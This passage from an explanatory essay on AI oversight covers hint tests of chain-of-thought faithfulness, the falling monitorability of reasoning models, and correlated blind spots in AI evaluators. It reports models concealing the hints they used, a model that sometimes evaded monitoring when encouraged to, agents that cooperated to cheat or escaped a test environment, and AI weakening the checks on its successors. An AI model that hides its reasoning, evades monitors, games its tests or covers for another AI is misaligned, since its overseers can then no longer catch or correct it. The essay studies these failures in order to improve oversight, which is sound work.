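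Recchia and colleagues also want every method to beat simply accepting the AI system's answer, which becomes harder to show as systems improve. If a system is right 95% of the time and judges using debate are right 97% of the time, a trial would need about 1,500 questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to examine the remaining errors separately, because a system trained to mislead might concentrate them on the questions that matter most.

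A correct verdict may not be enough if the judge reached it for a bad reason. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* hopes that people can trace any answer they rely on back to something a person fully understood. To test this, researchers could ask each judge which fact decided her verdict, then check whether that fact is true and supports the answer. A judge who picked the right side because it sounded more confident would fail this test.

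## Can AI systems be trusted to explain and judge one another?

In a debate between AI systems, a judge can check the deciding fact only if one of the systems mentions it. Even if AI systems became better than any expert at finding and explaining such facts, a system explaining its own reasoning could still leave out what produced its answer, and a second system checking the first could miss the same flaws.

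### Planting a hint

A common way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to plant a hint:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the model's chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

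Suppose the hint changes 40 answers out of 200, and the chain of thought acknowledges it in 10 of those 40. The model's score is 25%. In the other 30 cases, a reader sees an argument for C that never mentions the professor. The 160 unchanged answers don't count, because nothing shows that the hint affected them.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a longer explanation is not a sign of honesty. Models trained to exploit hints for reward admitted doing so less than 2% of the time.

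Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The least faithful model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of the answers it had changed, and the most faithful in 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did, so developers may be able to improve it. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that encouraged flattering the user, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

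These figures are not reliable evidence of progress since 2025, because most of the models are different and the scoring is uncertain. Young reports that three automatic ways of scoring the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A scorer has to decide, for example, whether an answer counts if the model mentions the professor's remark and then denies that it mattered.

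A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence but hide it from the user. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, directors who read only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

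*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also reason unfaithfully on standard test questions, where nobody has planted anything. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to contradictory questions, such as yes to both "Is bridge A longer than bridge B?" and "Is bridge B longer than bridge A?" Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

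The bank's engineer could adapt the hint test by having the first system rewrite the payment program several times with a speed test and several times without one. If the duplicate check disappeared only with the speed test, and the system's explanations never mentioned speed, she would have good evidence that those explanations were unfaithful. But to design this experiment, she would first have to suspect that the system had removed the check for speed.

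### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

A chain of thought can reveal a problem even if it is incomplete. If the first system had written that it could drop the duplicate check because no test used it, a monitor could have flagged the problem, even if the system had other reasons it never wrote down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

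On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial".

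According to documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI tested Astra under two conditions. In the first, testers did nothing to change what the model revealed, and in the second, they encouraged it to evade monitoring, which it sometimes managed to do. OpenAI stresses that its concern comes largely from the second kind of test, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

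The drop in flags is harder to interpret if monitors see less. Suppose Sol misbehaves 200 times and the monitor catches 90% of the cases, producing 180 flags, while Astra gets 90 flags. If the monitor still catches 90%, Astra misbehaved 100 times, but if it catches only 60%, Astra misbehaved 150 times. At 45%, Astra would have misbehaved as often as Sol. Monitors also see a model's actions, so their catch rate may not have fallen that much, but the number of flags alone isn't enough to tell whether Astra misbehaves less.

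OpenAI tries to keep a model's chain of thought useful for monitoring by not basing rewards on it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for training. One of them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not see this step-by-step reasoning. A penalty for cheating can teach a model to hide it better, and a penalty for writing down a plan to cheat can likewise teach it to leave the plan out. If the grader sees only the result, the model gets no extra reward for leaving out the plan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives this as the reason for the practice in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

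OpenAI has not always managed to follow this practice. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that graders saw the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

Pachocki expects the chain of thought to become less dependable even if graders never see it. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and they are getting better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

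Debate and recursive reward modelling have a particular problem because both reward an AI system for what it tells a judge. This puts a debater's public statements under the same pressure that OpenAI tries to keep off the chain of thought. Developers could reward only the public statements and have a monitor compare them with the private reasoning. But the same model writes both, so habits it learns from that reward might spread to its private reasoning.

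A change in how developers build models could hide the models' reasoning entirely. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety researchers were alarmed by Astra's use of *looped Transformers*, a design that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, wants an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

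OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests for other developers to use. In November 2026 it also proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

### When two evaluators miss the same flaw

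An AI system can report its reasoning faithfully and still be wrong, so a bank that uses one would want the system's work checked. Suppose the bank uses two AI evaluators that each miss 10% of flaws. Out of 1,000 flaws, the first misses 100. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the second misses about 10 of those 100, so 1% of all flaws get past both. If the second instead misses 60 of the 100, 6% get past both.

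In both cases each evaluator misses 100 flaws, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between two leading models' errors, which would mean that both models miss about 64 of the same flaws. They found a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, so if the person also missed 10%, the person and the model would both miss about 47. Pairing a model with a person would therefore help, but much less than two independent checks would.

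Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this overlap across many models. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two evaluators are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 82%, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they are instead both wrong on 6%, they are both right on 86% and agree on 92%. Their similarity is then (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, on a scale where independent evaluators score 0 and identical ones score 1. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in its answers.

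Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The researchers worry that people will rely more on AI evaluators as mistakes become harder to spot, while the evaluators increasingly share blind spots. The models tested date from early 2025 or before and answered multiple-choice questions, so the overlap in mistakes may be different for newer models reviewing long programs.

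AI models also give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Earlier studies that Goel and colleagues cite found that models also favour their own outputs.

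This may be the result of shared mistakes rather than favouritism in the usual sense. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Hiding the author's name might help with a human judge who favours friends, but it would not correct a shared mistake.

AI systems might also deliberately cover for one another. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien describe incidents in 2026 in which agents cooperated to cheat on tasks. These incidents make the worry reasonable, although cheating together is different from an evaluator protecting the system it is supposed to check.

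### AI systems that build the checks

Shared mistakes become harder to find when AI systems also help build the tools that check AI systems. If the bank asked its first system to write the tests for the new payment program, and that system did not account for duplicate payments, the tests would leave them out too. An evaluator trained or graded on those tests could score 100% even if it could not detect a missing duplicate check.

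*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem on a larger scale. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument.

One of the risks the reviewers identified is circular, because Google DeepMind uses AI to build, evaluate and interpret the safety systems meant to constrain AI. A model with the wrong aims could weaken those systems during its routine work, and the damage might not matter until the systems had to constrain a more capable successor months or years later. Another AI could check the evaluators, but it would need checking too. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this kind of sabotage as low to moderate, but rising.

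Barrett and colleagues are more worried about a scenario in which no system has bad aims. A team gives an AI system small jobs, sees that it does them well, and gradually hands over more with less supervision. Eventually nobody on the team understands the work well enough to notice when something goes wrong. They call this highly plausible without strong oversight. They also point out that severe harm doesn't require a cunning system. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike got through ordinary controls and disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers.

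The reviewers identified these risks by brainstorming and reading, and they give no case in which an AI system has weakened the checks on its successor. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used its safety argument to decide on deployment or published it only as research. Still, the overlap they describe between AI workers and AI checkers already exists elsewhere. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers, the model running the agents also confirmed each case of cheating.

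### What might make the checks more independent

Using evaluators from different model families would avoid the worst case, in which a model checks a copy of itself, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that it won't be enough. They found the growing overlap in mistakes between models from different developers, and the bias in marking extended beyond a judge's own family. Having different developers is therefore weak evidence that two evaluators are independent. It would be better to measure how often pairs of evaluators miss the same flaws and choose a pair that rarely does.

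Goel and colleagues also found that, across 12 pairs of models, a strong model trained by a weak one learned more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. This is a correlation. To show that the difference caused the gain, the researchers say they would need a way to make models less similar without making them less capable.

Developers could also reward evaluators for exposing one another's mistakes. This should make covering for one another less attractive, because an evaluator that kept quiet would miss out on a reward. The best evidence is Kenton and colleagues' debate trial, in which a critic made training more stable but also learned to exploit the judge. No reward can make an evaluator report a flaw it doesn't see, so the 60 flaws that both evaluators missed would still go unreported.

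People can find some of those shared blind spots by testing evaluators on cases with known answers. Suppose the bank's engineers plant 100 flaws and count how many get past both evaluators. If each evaluator misses 10% of flaws and their errors are independent, four or more flaws will get past both less than 2% of the time. If the true rate of shared misses is 6%, this will happen about 86% of the time. Four or more shared misses would therefore give the engineers good reason to stop treating the evaluators as independent, even if they didn't know why both had missed the same flaws.

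In July 2026, OpenAI did something similar by replaying a small set of past cases in which a model had misbehaved to test a new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. The company later replayed an incident from the same month in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the expanded monitoring alerted staff about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken in.

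These results are encouraging, but OpenAI knew about the incidents when it improved the monitoring, so they don't show how well the system would detect something new. A separate incident in September is better evidence because the system caught it as it happened rather than in a replay. During training, a model reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Still, one success doesn't show how many other incidents the system missed.

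Random checks can help find those misses. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first automatic screen for further review, while activity from its most advanced training runs and internal coding agents skips the screen and goes straight to an AI reviewer. Suppose the screen wrongly passes 60 dangerous actions. A 5% sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if the AI reviewer misses 60% of the dangerous actions in the sample, the chance that it finds at least one falls to about 70%. Having people read part of the sample could help, since their errors overlap less with a model's.

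Outside experts have found problems that OpenAI's own checks had left in place. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the monitoring system in July and August 2026. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this. The review lasted only three weeks, and each organisation sent one researcher. It shows that human experts with access to the code and staff can still find important flaws in AI oversight, but not how many remain.

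In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to longer assessments by four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to have six people work inside the company for four months. Among other things, they plan to test whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise to give them the same access as employees.

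Known cases may also be easier than the ones that matter, as planted flaws were for the detection method Wen and colleagues tried. The bank could reduce this problem by using real mistakes from its old systems as well as invented ones. It could also make several copies of the payment program, remove a different safeguard from each, and see whether its evaluators noticed, although its engineers could remove only the safeguards they knew about.
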